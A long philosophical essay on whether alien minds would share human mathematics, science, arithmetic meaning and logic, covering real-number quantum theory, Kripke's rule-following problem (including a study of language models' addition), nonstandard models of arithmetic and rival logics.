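*Quantum theory based on real numbers can be experimentally falsified* (Renou, Trillo, Weilenmann and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment for which quantum theory makes different predictions with real numbers than with complex ones. One source sends a pair of particles to two people, Alice and Bob, and an independent source sends another pair to Bob and Charlie. Bob measures his two particles together, and the researchers combine everyone's results into a score. Standard quantum theory, which uses complex numbers, allows a score of up to 6√2, or about 8.49. With only real numbers, the limit is about 7.66, provided that the theory combines systems by the usual rule, which multiplies each component of one system's description by each component of the other's. Several teams have since run versions of the experiment, and their results agreed with the complex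 theory. One, using superconducting circuits, scored about 8.09.

In 2025 other physicists dropped the assumption about combining systems. *Quantum mechanics based on real numbers* (2025) replaces the usual rule with a different requirement and recovers every prediction of the standard theory, including those for experiments with three or more parties. It concludes that complex numbers are "a matter of convenience". In *The Locality of Quantum Theory Does Not Require Complex Numbers*, Hoffreumon (2025) found two real-number theories in which an operation on one part of a system corresponds to something in that part's own mathematical description. One changes the combining rule, and the other keeps it but drops a positivity condition that the standard theory imposes on states and measurements.

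Others think the real theories have to assume too much. *Locality implies Complex Numbers in Quantum Mechanics* (2025) finds that, in the models it considers, real numbers reproduce the standard theory with independent sources only by adding hidden connections between distant places. *Partial independence suffices to rule out Real Quantum Theory experimentally* (2025) calculates how strongly the supposedly independent sources would have to be correlated for a real theory to match the experiment. The argument has continued into 2026 with *Quantum theory based on real numbers cannot be experimentally falsified* (2026) and, in October, *Clarifications on the Experimental Status of Real Quantum Theory* (2026).

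Both sides accept the measurements but disagree about which rules for combining systems are reasonable, and no experiment can decide that alone. The successful real-number theory of 2025 is also a one-to-one translation of the complex one. Aliens who used it would share the structure of our quantum theory even if they had never heard of the square root of −1. Their theory would contain something that behaves the same way, such as a quarter turn, which reverses an arrow's direction when done twice.

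### Would their physics match ours?

*Do Aliens Speak Physics?* (2025), by the particle physicist Daniel Whiteson and the cartoonist Andy Warner, argues that physicists are too confident that alien science would resemble theirs. Aliens might not do science at all, might describe nature without our kind of mathematics, might ask different questions because they have different senses, or might not accept what we count as an explanation. Field's work supports part of this case by giving an actual example of a familiar theory stated in unfamiliar terms.

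Physicists can reply that some results do not depend on who measures them. Hydrogen gives off red light at one wavelength and ultraviolet light at another, and the red wavelength is 5.4 times the ultraviolet one in any units. Aliens with good enough instruments would find the same ratio, and anyone who builds a working radio must design it around the same physics of waves.

But they need not explain it as we do, and humans have explained it in different ways. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for hydrogen's visible light that used whole numbers, but he did not know why it worked. In 1913 Niels Bohr derived it from a picture of electrons on fixed orbits, which physicists later abandoned, and in 1926 Erwin Schrödinger derived it again from waves. The whole numbers appear in all three accounts, though, and 1, 2 and 3 give the ratio of 5.4, which is (1 − 1/4) divided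 by (1/4 − 1/9).

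## How different could alien mathematics and science be?

Balmer, Bohr and Schrödinger all wanted to explain the light that hydrogen gives off, but another species might never have been interested in it. The American philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued for decades that beings with other senses and needs would ask different questions about nature and so develop a different science.

Rescher (2020), in *The Realm of Facts*, identifies alien science by a purpose it shares with ours, which is to explain, predict and control nature. He doesn't require shared beliefs, because the theories of the earliest Greek philosophers barely resemble modern physics, and we still count them as its ancestors.

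Beings with that purpose could still investigate very different things. Humans took up astronomy because they can see the sky and their food depends on the seasons. Porpoises might develop a sophisticated theory of moving water but no theory of crystals, and mole-like creatures might never think of optics. Beings on a planet without lodestones or thunderstorms might have no reason to study electricity and magnetism. The order of discovery could differ too. Freitas suggests that if Newton had started from geology instead of astronomy, the laws of heat and diffusion might have come before those of motion and gravity.

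Rescher also expects different concepts. The ancient physician Galen explained disease by an imbalance of bodily fluids, while Pasteur explained it by bacteria, which have no place in Galen's scheme. The gap between us and aliens could be much wider. Jellyfish-like creatures in a soupy sea might have an arithmetic that only compares amounts and a geometry that describes how things connect but not their size. Such an arithmetic sounds like the approximate number system of monkeys and crows. But comparisons can also support advanced science, as Field's version of Newton's theory shows.

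The physicist Edward Purcell claimed that we share mathematics, physics and astronomy with any aliens we might correspond with. Rescher replies that a shared world does not guarantee shared ideas about it. People have thought of the Sun as a god, a mass of fire and a thermonuclear reactor, and a botanist, a chemist and a woodcarver notice different things about the same piece of driftwood.

The botanist and the woodcarver do not contradict each other, and either could learn what the other knows. The ideas about the Sun do conflict, and astronomers stopped thinking of it as a fire because an ordinary fire of that size and brightness would burn out within thousands of years. Aliens who asked how long their own star had been shining would run into the same difficulty. We are also unlikely to hear from Rescher's strangest scientists, since beings who never studied electricity and magnetism would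 not send radio signals.

### Could successful science have turned out otherwise?

Rescher's examples are mostly about what a species investigates, while the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking was more concerned with what it would find. In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?* (2000), he asked whether, if our results on some subject are correct, any other successful investigation of roughly the same subject would at least imply them. He deliberately left the question open in that paper.

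Martin (2013), in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, describes the two extremes that Hacking had in mind. Andrew Pickering, who wrote a history of particle physics, argued that physicists could have been just as successful without arriving at quarks, the particles that make up protons, if they had kept their older detectors instead of moving to particle accelerators. The physicist Sheldon Glashow thought that intelligent aliens would find laws equivalent to ours. Hacking asked how Glashow could know that aliens would care what protons are made of. If Glashow added the condition that they ask the same questions, use the same instruments and start from the same assumptions, he would be claiming only that identical investigations have identical results.

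Hacking's view falls between the two. History and culture determine which questions make sense to scientists at a given time, but the proper answer to each question is more or less inevitable. Another science could therefore be very different from ours without contradicting it. It is hard to say whether Hacking's view holds for quarks, because physicists can disagree about when a question has been properly answered. It is easier to accept for arithmetic. Nobody has to ask for the prime factors of 1,679, but anyone who works them out correctly will get 23 and 73.

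Aylward argues in *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation* that people can judge inevitability case by case, without taking a side about science as a whole. The same goes for mathematics, where a good argument that counting is inevitable doesn't show that set theory is.

### A mind with nothing to count

The physicist Carlo Rovelli doubts that even counting is inevitable. In *Michelangelo's Stone* (2015), he argues that if the Platonists' independent world of mathematics contains everything that follows from every consistent set of axioms, it is like a block of marble that contains every possible statue. Nearly all of that mathematics would interest no one, and the achievement lies in choosing what to keep, as it does for a sculptor. Rovelli thinks humans chose their mathematics to suit their own circumstances.

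Rovelli gives geometry as an example. Euclid's geometry grew out of measuring land in Egypt, which is small compared with the Earth, so the Earth's curvature hardly mattered. On a smaller planet, he argues, mathematicians would have begun with the geometry of a sphere, which is simpler in some ways. If the sphere's radius is the unit of length, the area of a triangle is the sum of its angles, in radians, minus π. A triangle that runs from the north pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round it and back to the pole has three right angles, so its area is 3π/2 − π = π/2, one-eighth of the sphere.

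But Rovelli's claim that the planet need be only "a bit smaller than ours" can't be right for people who measure fields. If a right-angled triangle has two sides of 100 meters, the Earth's curvature makes the third side about three billionths of a meter shorter than it would be on a flat surface. For the difference to reach a centimeter, the planet would need a radius of about 3.4 kilometers. Farmers on any planet large enough to hold an atmosphere would find flat geometry useful, though they might study spheres as well.

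Rovelli also points out that humans did without matrix algebra for millennia and Heisenberg had to reinvent it. But Heisenberg's multiplication rule matched the one mathematicians already had, which looks more like evidence of convergence.

Rovelli's boldest example is a fluid mind that evolved on a planet like Jupiter, where nothing is solid and everything varies smoothly from place to place. Thick clouds hide the stars, and the planet always keeps the same face to its sun, so there are no days to count. Such a mind might develop geometry, real numbers (the numbers that measure continuous quantities) and differential equations, which describe smooth change, without ever listing things one by one. Rovelli suspects that counting comes naturally to us because we live in groups of separate individuals.

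The fluid mind might still find things to count. Rovelli is right that nobody can say how many waves there are on a choppy lake, but some features of fluids are distinct and long-lasting. In 2017 NASA's Juno spacecraft photographed eight cyclones arranged around a ninth at Jupiter's north pole, and five around a sixth at the south pole. A steady wave that runs all the way round a planet must also have a whole number of crests, or it would not join up with itself.

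Rovelli imagines the mind as a single being spread over the planet, so it has no companions to count. *Would aliens understand lambda calculus* (Petricek, 2018) similarly suggests that the thinking ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* might have only the number one. But the ocean could probably get to two. *Exploring the Mathematics of Extraterrestrial Minds* (Abdulzada, 2025) presents George Wilkens's thesis that any being who understands order can understand a set of two things. Even if temperature varies smoothly, choosing one temperature divides all the others into those above it and those below. Getting from two to the endless sequence of whole numbers takes more than this.

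The mind Rovelli imagines could reach the whole numbers through its own mathematics. The logician Alfred Tarski showed that nobody can single out the whole numbers among the real numbers using only addition, multiplication and order, so a mind could do a good deal of algebra and geometry without them. But Rovelli also assumes this mind has differential equations. One of the simplest describes anything that is pulled back toward a resting point in proportion to its distance from that point. The solution is a sine wave, which crosses zero at equal intervals, so each crossing has exactly one next crossing. If the first gap is the unit of length, the crossings after the starting point lie at 1, 2, 3 and so on, and adding or multiplying their positions gives ordinary arithmetic.

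Rovelli allows that the fluid mind might discover arithmetic when it reached quantum theory, in which physicists count particles. It could discover arithmetic much earlier by studying vibrations, but it might still find the crossings uninteresting, just as Whyte's radio astronomers take no interest in the factors of 1,679.

*Science is indeed special* (Keaton, 2017), a physicist's letter, describes the opposite case, an imaginary cold, dark planet whose inhabitants are so small that they see single particles of light and feel single atoms. They experience everything in sudden jumps and do not think of time as flowing. They would presumably find counting easy and smooth change hard to imagine.

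### Mathematics from the body

In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), Lakoff and Núñez explain in more detail how bodily experience could produce arithmetic. They argue that people are born with a grasp of very small numbers and extend it by metaphor, reasoning about abstract things as if they were familiar ones. In Petricek's retelling of their account, we treat a number as a collection of objects and adding as putting two collections together. A cook who puts onions and then carrots into a soup ends up with the same vegetables as one who starts with the carrots. Applied to numbers, this becomes the law that a + b = b + a.

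The metaphor does not explain zero very well, because an empty pot is hardly a collection. People can use another metaphor for zero, in which numbers are places along a path and zero is where the walker starts.

Mathematicians who reviewed the book objected that how people come to understand a statement is different from what it means. A person may think of 7 as a heap of stones and then as a point on a line without changing her mind about any theorem. The soup also cannot make the law true, because we judge whether an experience is a good model of addition partly by whether it obeys addition's laws, and we reject merging raindrops for that reason. The law also follows from Peano's axioms by induction, and a computer can check the proof without any such experience.

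Lakoff and Núñez could reply that they are explaining human mathematics, the only kind we know. Their theory suggests that creatures with other bodies would find other ideas easy. But their metaphors agree with one another. Walking two steps and then three covers the same distance as walking three and then two, and two lengths laid end to end have the same total in either order. A being that had never seen a collection of objects could still learn by moving or measuring that the order of addition doesn't matter.

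### Two histories

In *Proofs and Refutations*, Lakatos traced the history of the word "polyhedron" to show that mathematicians revise their concepts as they go. In the 1750s Leonhard Euler published a formula for solids with flat faces: the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

Then mathematicians found exceptions. A picture frame made of four pieces joined at the corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so the formula gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. One solid with star-shaped faces that cross each other gives −6. Some mathematicians refused to call such solids polyhedra, some restricted the formula to simpler solids, and others went back to the proof to find the step that failed.

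Another civilization could easily have drawn the boundary elsewhere. But the two sides always agreed that the frame gives 0, and that number turned out to depend on how many holes go through the solid. As long as no face has a hole in it and no faces cross, one hole gives 0, two holes give −2, and so on. Mathematicians could not have changed this pattern by redefining a word.

The other history concerns highly divisible numbers, which have more divisors than any smaller number. For example, 12 has six (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12), and no smaller number has more than four. In *Meta Math!*, Chaitin wonders whether primes would reappear if history ran again, and discusses how two very different investigators found highly divisible numbers. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan published a long study of them in 1915, and Lenat's program AM came upon them in the 1970s. The idea is a short step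 from counting divisors, since primes are the numbers above 1 with the fewest divisors, and one can also ask which numbers have the most for their size.

This is modest evidence that the concept was there to be found. But AM's search was not independent of human mathematics, since Lenat wrote its rules for judging what is interesting and Lisp gave it a head start.

### Translation

Even if two civilizations start in different places, their ideas may turn out to be equivalent. The best example comes from the 1930s, when several logicians arrived at equivalent definitions of what a person can calculate by following fixed rules. Turing used his tape machines. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, in which everything is a function and calculating means substituting one expression into another. It has no digits, so the number 3 is a function that applies another function three times, and adding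 2 means applying it three times and then twice more. Kurt Gödel, building on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used equations that define a function's value from its earlier values.

These definitions look very different, but they pick out the same calculations. Turing proved this for his machines and the lambda calculus. *Measure for Measure* describes the natural conclusion from such cases, that a result several people reach independently must in some sense be inevitable.

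Petricek is less impressed, because modern logic and the lambda calculus both grew out of the effort, led by the mathematician David Hilbert, to give mathematics secure foundations. People who work on the same problem in the same community may produce similar answers. That is a fair warning, but it explains some later cases less well. In the 1980s Wolfram studied all 256 rules for a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends only on its own color and those of its two neighbors. He listed every possible rule and designed none of them for calculating, but his assistant Matthew Cook later proved that one of them, given a suitable starting row, can carry out any calculation a Turing machine can. Everyone involved was human, but the equivalences are theorems, so aliens who came up with any one of these systems could do the same calculations.

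Translation can also lose information, as Jannes's example of two springs illustrates. A weight on an ideal spring takes the same time to complete a wide swing as a narrow one, but on a less regular spring it generally does not. Physicists can describe either weight by its energy, which stays constant, and by a second quantity that increases steadily with time. In these terms both springs have the same equations, and they differ only in the rules for converting the two quantities back into the weight's position. If aliens sent us the equations without those rules, we could solve them and still not know which spring the aliens meant.

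## If two minds agree on every sum, do they mean the same by addition?

Any finite list of sums fits more than one operation. So even if we traded sums by radio with another civilization for ten thousand years and never disagreed, their sign for addition might not mean the same as ours, though we would probably conclude that it did. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem about rules of every kind. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave it its best-known form in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, using addition as his example.

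### Plus and quus

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A skeptic objects that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All your earlier sums fit quus as well as plus, so she says that to go on as before you should answer 5. The number 57 is only an example, since for everyone there are numbers too large for them to have ever added.

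According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the skeptic grants you perfect recall of everything you have ever done or thought, then asks which of these facts makes it true that you meant plus. If none does, you did not mean plus rather than quus, and the same argument works for any other word. Kripke presented the argument without endorsing it. He thought anyone who sincerely proposed quus would be crazy, but the proposal is not logically impossible, so some fact about you ought to rule it out.

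You might reply that you learned a general method for adding two heaps of marbles, which is to push them together and count. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the skeptic answers that by "count" you may have meant *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it, unless someone made it by joining two heaps and at least one of them had 57 or more marbles. In that case, the answer is 5. The skeptic can respond the same way to any further rule you offer to explain what you meant by "count".

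### What could rule out quus?

Perhaps you meant plus because you would have answered 125 if anyone had asked, just as a glass that never breaks is still fragile because it would break if dropped. But people can add only numbers of a limited size before they die, so the skeptic can switch to *skaddition*, which gives the ordinary sum for all numbers small enough for you to add in your lifetime and 5 for the rest. The problem is worse between species, because if the limits of what we can add were part of what we mean, a species with longer lives or better memories would mean something different by "plus" even if it had learned addition from us.

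The philosopher Simon Blackburn answered that a glass is also disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, though it will never get there, and that we can likewise ask what you would do if your abilities were greater. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would be the same kind of thing there, whereas you would need a brain the size of the universe to add some numbers. With such a brain you might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say you have the potential to be a world champion.

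Dispositions also include mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and if his dispositions settle what he means, he is correctly applying some other operation. In 2020 Jared Warren proposed counting only the answers people give when they are clear-headed. The Stanford reply is that a clear-headed person might still mean something like quus and be getting it wrong. For an alien, we would first have to find out what counts as clear-headed. Likewise, a visitor who knew nothing about human bodies could tell a drunk accountant from a sober one only by checking whose sums were right.

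Simplicity looks more promising, since quus is defined as plus with an exception added. Scientists have good reasons to prefer simple theories, and Rachel Reddick relied on simple guesses when she decoded Busch's message. But simplicity helps us choose the better guess about what you meant, while the skeptic is asking what makes it true that you meant plus. You also do not seem to guess about your own meaning, since you know that 125 fits it without inferring this from your past answers.

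We can only guess what aliens mean, and what is simple can depend on the mind. For example, "bent" addition gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and one more than the sum otherwise, so that 68 and 57 make 126. A mind that had bent addition as a basic operation would find ours more complicated, because it would have to subtract 1 from the bent sum whenever either number was 57 or more. Kolmogorov's measure of complexity also depends on the choice of basic operations when descriptions are very short. Still, a mind that arrived at addition by counting would find ours simpler, because bent addition would need an extra rule.

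The philosopher David Lewis looked for a kind of simplicity that doesn't depend on language. He argued in 1983 that all cases of adding are alike in a way that cases of quadding are not, and that this is a fact about the operations themselves. If a word means the most natural thing that fits how people use it, then you meant plus. Of all the replies, this one would best support agreement between species, since an alien whose answers fitted both operations would also mean plus, whatever its brain was like. But it is also the hardest to believe. Lewis needed natural properties to explain things like why objects with the same charge behave alike, and Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and functions on numbers. Lewis's account also gives speakers surprisingly little control over what they mean.

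Kripke's solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, was to stop looking for a fact about the individual that settles what he means. On this account, we are entitled to say that Jones means addition if his answers usually agree with ours and his wrong answers look like slips. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 would not look like a slip. The practice is useful because a grocer and a customer who agree about "five" can do business. It is a brute fact about human life that people agree. Blackburn replied that a community is finite too. All the humans who ever live will add only numbers up to a certain size, so humanity might mean skaddition, which matches addition up to that size and differs beyond it.

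If meaning the same by addition depends on belonging to a shared community, the prospects for two species are poor, much as de Bruin argued in *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Mathematics and the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. Two civilizations could in principle form a community by correcting each other's sums. But if they lived a thousand light-years apart, each would have to wait two thousand years to learn how the other had responded to a correction.

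I do not think any of these replies defeats the skeptic on her own terms, though some philosophers, including John McDowell, think those terms are confused. In their view, someone trained to add applies the rule without interpreting it first. The skeptic's doubt applies as much to your neighbor, and to what you yourself meant yesterday, as it does to aliens. Anyone who is satisfied that the neighbor means addition needs some further reason to doubt that an alien with the same answers does.

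### Kripke's problem put to language models

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*, treat the training of a language model as a real case of Kripke's finite record. A language model learns from examples of how people use words, and they ask whether it has learned the rule or only the examples. They trained six models further on 50,000 sums each, with numbers up to a fixed length, then tested them on longer numbers. Lucie-7B, a French model trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, got 98.6% of sums within that length exactly right, but 13.6% with one or two extra digits and 2.3% with three or four. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, fell from 94% to 0.1% with one or two extra digits.

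Some changes helped, such as marking each digit's column. A version of the small model Qwen3-0.6B given these markers got 34% of answers right with three or four extra digits, while the ordinary version got none right.

The team also put a rule for adding column by column in the prompt. With it, the larger Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit ones. Its answers often didn't follow from the steps it wrote down. For 55,900 + 40,560, its steps led to 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460. It applied the rule correctly in only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit answers. Longer numbers also hurt its performance on word problems. The model found the right formula for 191 of 214 problems, and used it correctly in 181 of these when the quantities were ordinary, but in only 90 when the largest quantity had 13 digits.

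These failures do not show that the models mean something else by "plus". Llama-3.2-1B behaves as if it had learned an operation that matches addition up to 15 digits and then differs from it, and on the simplest dispositional view that operation is what it means by "plus". But most people would fail to add two 35-digit numbers in their heads, and nobody concludes that they mean skaddition. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer sums test both the ability to represent long numerals and the ability to apply the rule. The tests with prompts were also narrow, because the researchers switched off the Qwen models' extended reasoning. They note that tools might let the models add longer numbers.

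The researchers recognize that better results would not have answered Kripke either, because any test covers only finitely many sums. They suggest testing whether a model can form a general rule with variables and apply it repeatedly. That would be a more demanding test of skill, but the skeptic could still ask what the model meant by the variables. They also notice a difference that bears on Kripke's own solution. Other people keep correcting a human speaker, while a model taking a test is scored only against a fixed list of past judgments.

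### Numbers beyond the ordinary ones

A mind that accepted Peano's axioms could not mean quus. Since 56 quus 56 is 112, the rule for addition would make 56 quus 57 the next number, 113, but it is 5. The skeptic could still ask what the mind meant by "every number". Even if we set her aside, the axioms do not settle which numbers there are.

Suppose we add a new name, c, to the language of arithmetic, and add endlessly many new axioms to Peano's: c is greater than 0, c is greater than 1, c is greater than 2, and so on. A proof of a contradiction would have finitely many steps, so it could use only finitely many of the new axioms. If the last one it used was "c is greater than 1,000,000", then all the axioms in the proof would be true of the ordinary numbers with c as 1,000,001, so they could not contradict one another. The whole list is therefore consistent, and Gödel proved in 1930 that every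 consistent list of axioms of this kind has a model. In that model, all of Peano's axioms hold and c is larger than every ordinary number. Logicians call this a compactness argument and the result a nonstandard model.

The model must contain much more than c. Every number except 0 has one just before it, so there is a c − 1, a c − 2 and so on, all of them larger than every ordinary number. There is also a c + 1, a 2c, and a number halfway to c (rounded down if c is odd). After the ordinary numbers come infinitely many rows of numbers, each without a beginning or an end.

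Peano's induction axioms allow all this because they cover only properties that one can express in the language of arithmetic, and being an ordinary number is not one of them. If it were, induction would prove that every number is ordinary, since 0 is ordinary and so is the number after any ordinary number.

Button and Smith, in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, distinguish this problem from Kripke's. A person who meant quus would eventually get some sum wrong, but a mind with extra numbers would agree with us about every sum of ordinary ones. It could even agree with us about every statement in the language of arithmetic, because the compactness argument still works if we start from all the true statements instead of Peano's axioms.

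Other nonstandard models would lead to disagreements. Suppose the Antihydra machine never stops but Peano's axioms cannot prove this. Then in some model of the axioms the machine does "stop", after a number of steps larger than any ordinary number.

### Could anyone calculate with the extra numbers?

In 1959 the logician Stanley Tennenbaum proved that no computer program can calculate with such numbers. Tennenbaum's theorem applies to any nonstandard model whose elements we can label 0, 1, 2 and so on. Whatever order we label them in, no program can take the labels of any two elements and return the label of their sum, and none can do this for products.

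*Tennenbaum's Theorem* (Smith 2014) sets out the proof in stages, starting from a task that no program can do. The task is to sort all programs, answering yes if a program prints 0, no if it prints 1, and either yes or no otherwise. If some program, a sorter, could do this, we could write another program that gives its own code to the sorter, then prints 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The sorter's answer about that program would be wrong, so no such sorter exists.

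But every nonstandard model contains an element that encodes a sorter's answers. Each program can be assigned a prime, with 2 for the first, 3 for the second, 5 for the third, and so on. Some element d of the model is divisible by a program's prime if the program prints 0, but not if it prints 1. An ordinary number could not do this for infinitely many programs, since it has only finitely many prime factors.

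Suppose that a computer could add in the model. To find out whether d is divisible by 3, it would try one element after another until it found an e for which e + e + e equals d or falls short of it by 1 or 2. Peano's axioms guarantee that such an e exists. The computer could do the same for every other prime, which would make it the impossible sorter.

Unusual notation would not help the aliens much, even if they wrote the same number in several ways, as we write 1/2 and 2/4. In *Computable Quotient Presentations of Models of Arithmetic and Set Theory*, Godziszewski and Hamkins proved that nonstandard models would still be uncomputable, so long as a program could list all the pairs of labels that stand for the same number.

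Induction is essential, however. The Open Logic Project's *Computable Models of Arithmetic* describes a weaker set of axioms, without induction, that has a computable nonstandard model. One such model has a single extra element that is its own successor, and adding anything to it gives the same element back. Induction excludes this model because 0 is not its own successor, and if n is not its own successor, neither is n + 1, so no number can be.

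In *Computational Structuralism*, Halbach and Horsten (2005) defend an argument that the theorem suggests. People learn addition as something they can calculate. If the numbers they have in mind obey Peano's axioms and addition on them is computable, those numbers must be the ordinary ones. The same would be true of any species that accepts the axioms and does sums, whatever its senses or history.

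Button and Smith think the argument is sound but would not convince anyone who needed convincing. A function is computable if a computer could work out each answer in a finite number of steps. "Finite" here means that we can count the steps with an ordinary number, and the question was whether we have the ordinary numbers in mind. They compare it with a much simpler argument that nobody would expect to persuade a skeptic: our numbers are the ordinary ones because, when we count backward from any of them, we always reach 0 after finitely many steps.

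Halbach and Horsten had anticipated this and said that by "computable" they meant what people can actually do with written signs. But, as Button and Smith reply, people can actually do only fairly small sums. To go further, we have to talk about what people could do in principle, in any finite number of steps. *Models and Computability* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the theorem, that part of our vocabulary for computation is relative to a model.

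Button and Smith also doubt that the skeptic has a real problem. To raise it, she has to distinguish standard models from nonstandard ones, so she must already understand the distinction she claims nobody can grasp. Even if she is right, the theorem is useful for comparing two species that both do sums and accept induction, because it reduces the question of whether they have the same numbers to whether they agree about which processes end.

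### Dedekind's proof

The German mathematician Richard Dedekind had given a more direct argument in 1888. He used a stronger form of induction that covers every collection of numbers, including those nobody can describe. Logicians call an axiom second-order when it covers all collections in this way.

Any two structures that obey the stronger axioms, perhaps our numbers and an alien civilization's, differ only in what their elements are called. To show this, we pair our 0 with theirs, and whenever two numbers are partners, we pair the numbers that come next. The collection of our numbers that have a partner contains 0, and whenever it contains a number, it contains the next one, so by the stronger induction it contains all our numbers. The same reasoning shows that all of theirs have partners. The axioms about "next" ensure that no number has two partners, and since the rules for adding and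 multiplying depend only on 0 and "next", sums match sums and products match products. Dedekind's axioms also rule out nonstandard models, because the ordinary numbers in such a model form a collection that contains 0 and the number after each of its members, yet leaves out c.

Whether this settles the matter depends on what "every collection" means. In 1950 the logician Leon Henkin showed that one can read the phrase as covering only a limited stock of collections and keep all the usual rules of proof. On that reading, nonstandard models are possible again. Defenders of Dedekind reply that mathematicians who say "every collection" mean all collections, not a limited stock. Their opponents answer that this explains our grasp of 0, 1, 2 and 3 by assuming a grasp of all infinite collections, which is much harder to believe we have.

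In 1990 the philosopher Charles Parsons described how two speakers could show that their numbers match without talking about "every collection" of numbers. Each starts with Peano's induction axioms and is willing to apply them to new words, including words learned from the other. The speakers can then introduce a word for the pairing between their numbers, and each can prove by induction that all of his or her numbers have partners. A skeptic could still say that both have extra numbers beyond the ordinary ones. But then their extra numbers would match too, and the two speakers would mean the same by addition even if neither meant what the rest of us do.

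Parsons's speakers have to understand each other well enough to use each other's words in their own proofs. Two civilizations in conversation might reach that understanding, but the recipients of a single message could not ask the senders whether their own pairing of the numbers was correct.

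## Must every reasoner use classical logic?

Parsons's two speakers can show that their numbers match only if each accepts the steps in the other's proofs. Human mathematicians mostly use classical logic, in which every statement is true or false and a contradiction implies everything, but aliens might use a different logic.

The German logician Gottlob Frege considered this possibility in 1893. Some of his contemporaries thought the laws of logic describe how human minds happen to work. Frege asked them to imagine beings whose laws of thought directly contradict ours. His opponents would have to say that those laws hold for the beings and ours for us. Frege saw the beings' thinking as "a hitherto unknown kind of madness".

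Frege's remark could mean that these beings reason badly or that they do not reason at all, and his writings offer some support for each reading. He held that logical laws prescribe how one ought to think, which suggests that beings who broke them would be thinking incorrectly. *Logical Aliens?* (2022) defends this view by arguing that the laws hold independently of us. But Frege also suggested that anyone who discards a law such as "everything is identical to itself" ends up abandoning judgment altogether. In *Search for Logically Alien Thought*, James Conant discusses a tradition from Immanuel Kant to Frege in which illogical thought is not really thought. Descartes, by contrast, believed that God could have made contradictions true, and that our inability to conceive of this comes only from the minds God gave us.

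We may be able to combine the two readings of Frege by comparing reasoning to chess. A player who moves a knight wrongly but takes the move back when told is playing chess badly, while someone who sees nothing wrong with moving any piece anywhere is not playing chess. Similarly, beings who contradicted themselves but cared when others pointed it out would be poor reasoners. If they never cared, we would have little reason to think their signals were statements.

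### Changing the subject

We could identify beings with a different logic only by translating what they said, and Quine thought we should doubt any translation that had them rejecting our logic. *Disagreement about logic* (Hjortland, 2019) quotes Quine's example of a man who follows our laws for "and" whenever he uses "or", and our laws for "or" whenever he uses "and". We would conclude that he had swapped the words. Quine took the same view of a logician who denies the law of non-contradiction by claiming that some statements and their negations are both true: "when he tries to deny the doctrine he only changes the subject."

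A case from the history of logic fits Quine's description. Aristotle inferred "some A are B" from "all A are B". Modern logicians do not, because they count "all unicorns have horns" as true if there are no unicorns. Nobody needs to decide who was right, since a modern logician can express Aristotle's claim by adding "and there are some A".

Yet in 1951 Quine had written that no statement is immune to revision, citing a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by changing logic. Hilary Putnam took up the idea in 1968, claiming that logic is as empirical as geometry. He challenged the distributive law, which says, for example, that if Ann is in Paris and it is either Monday or Tuesday, then either Ann is in Paris and it is Monday, or Ann is in Paris and it is Tuesday.

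Photons seem to break this law if we define "or" the way Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed in 1936. Light can have a vertical, horizontal or diagonal polarization, and we can draw each as a line through the center of a page. Birkhoff and von Neumann took "and" to mean what two lines share, and "or" to mean the smallest flat space that contains both. The vertical and horizontal lines together fill the whole page, so "vertical or horizontal" is true of every such photon, including a diagonal one. But the diagonal line meets each of the others only at the center, which represents no photon. A diagonal photon is therefore "diagonal and (vertical or horizontal)" without being "diagonal and vertical" or "diagonal and horizontal".

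Putnam hoped that giving up the distributive law would remove the paradoxes of quantum theory, including the puzzle of how a measurement produces one definite result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Logic and Probability Theory* reports that most experts regard this as a mistake. They can keep ordinary logic by reading the theory as describing the results of measurements, some of which nobody can make together. Physicists also use ordinary logic to prove their theorems about the lines. Putnam later gave up quantum logic, and according to Conant he came to think that at least one principle could not be revised, namely that not every statement is both true and false.

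Putnam had a better case against Quine's charge of changing the subject. As Hjortland explains, the quantum "or" obeys most of the laws of the ordinary one, and Putnam thought our notion of "change of meaning" was too imprecise to settle whether it is a new word. The same is true of the most important rival to classical logic in mathematics.

### Which case holds?

In the early twentieth century, the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer objected to the law of excluded middle, the rule that "A or not A" holds for every statement A. In the intuitionistic logic that grew out of his work, a mathematician may assert "A or not A" only when there is a way to prove one of the two. We can assert "23 is prime or it is not" because we can check, but we cannot yet assert "Antihydra stops or it does not" because no one knows how to prove either.

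A short proof shows what depends on the choice of logic. It proves that an irrational number (one that is not a fraction of whole numbers) raised to an irrational power can be rational. The square root of 2 is irrational, so the proof starts with √2 raised to the power √2.

- If that number is rational, it is the example we want.
- If it is irrational, raise it to the power √2 again. The exponents multiply, so the result is √2 to the power 2, which is 2, and again we have an example.

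A classical mathematician accepts this proof, since every number is rational or irrational. An intuitionist asks which case holds, but the proof doesn't establish this, so we can't tell which of the two candidates is correct. A much harder argument from the 1930s shows that √2 to the power √2 is irrational.

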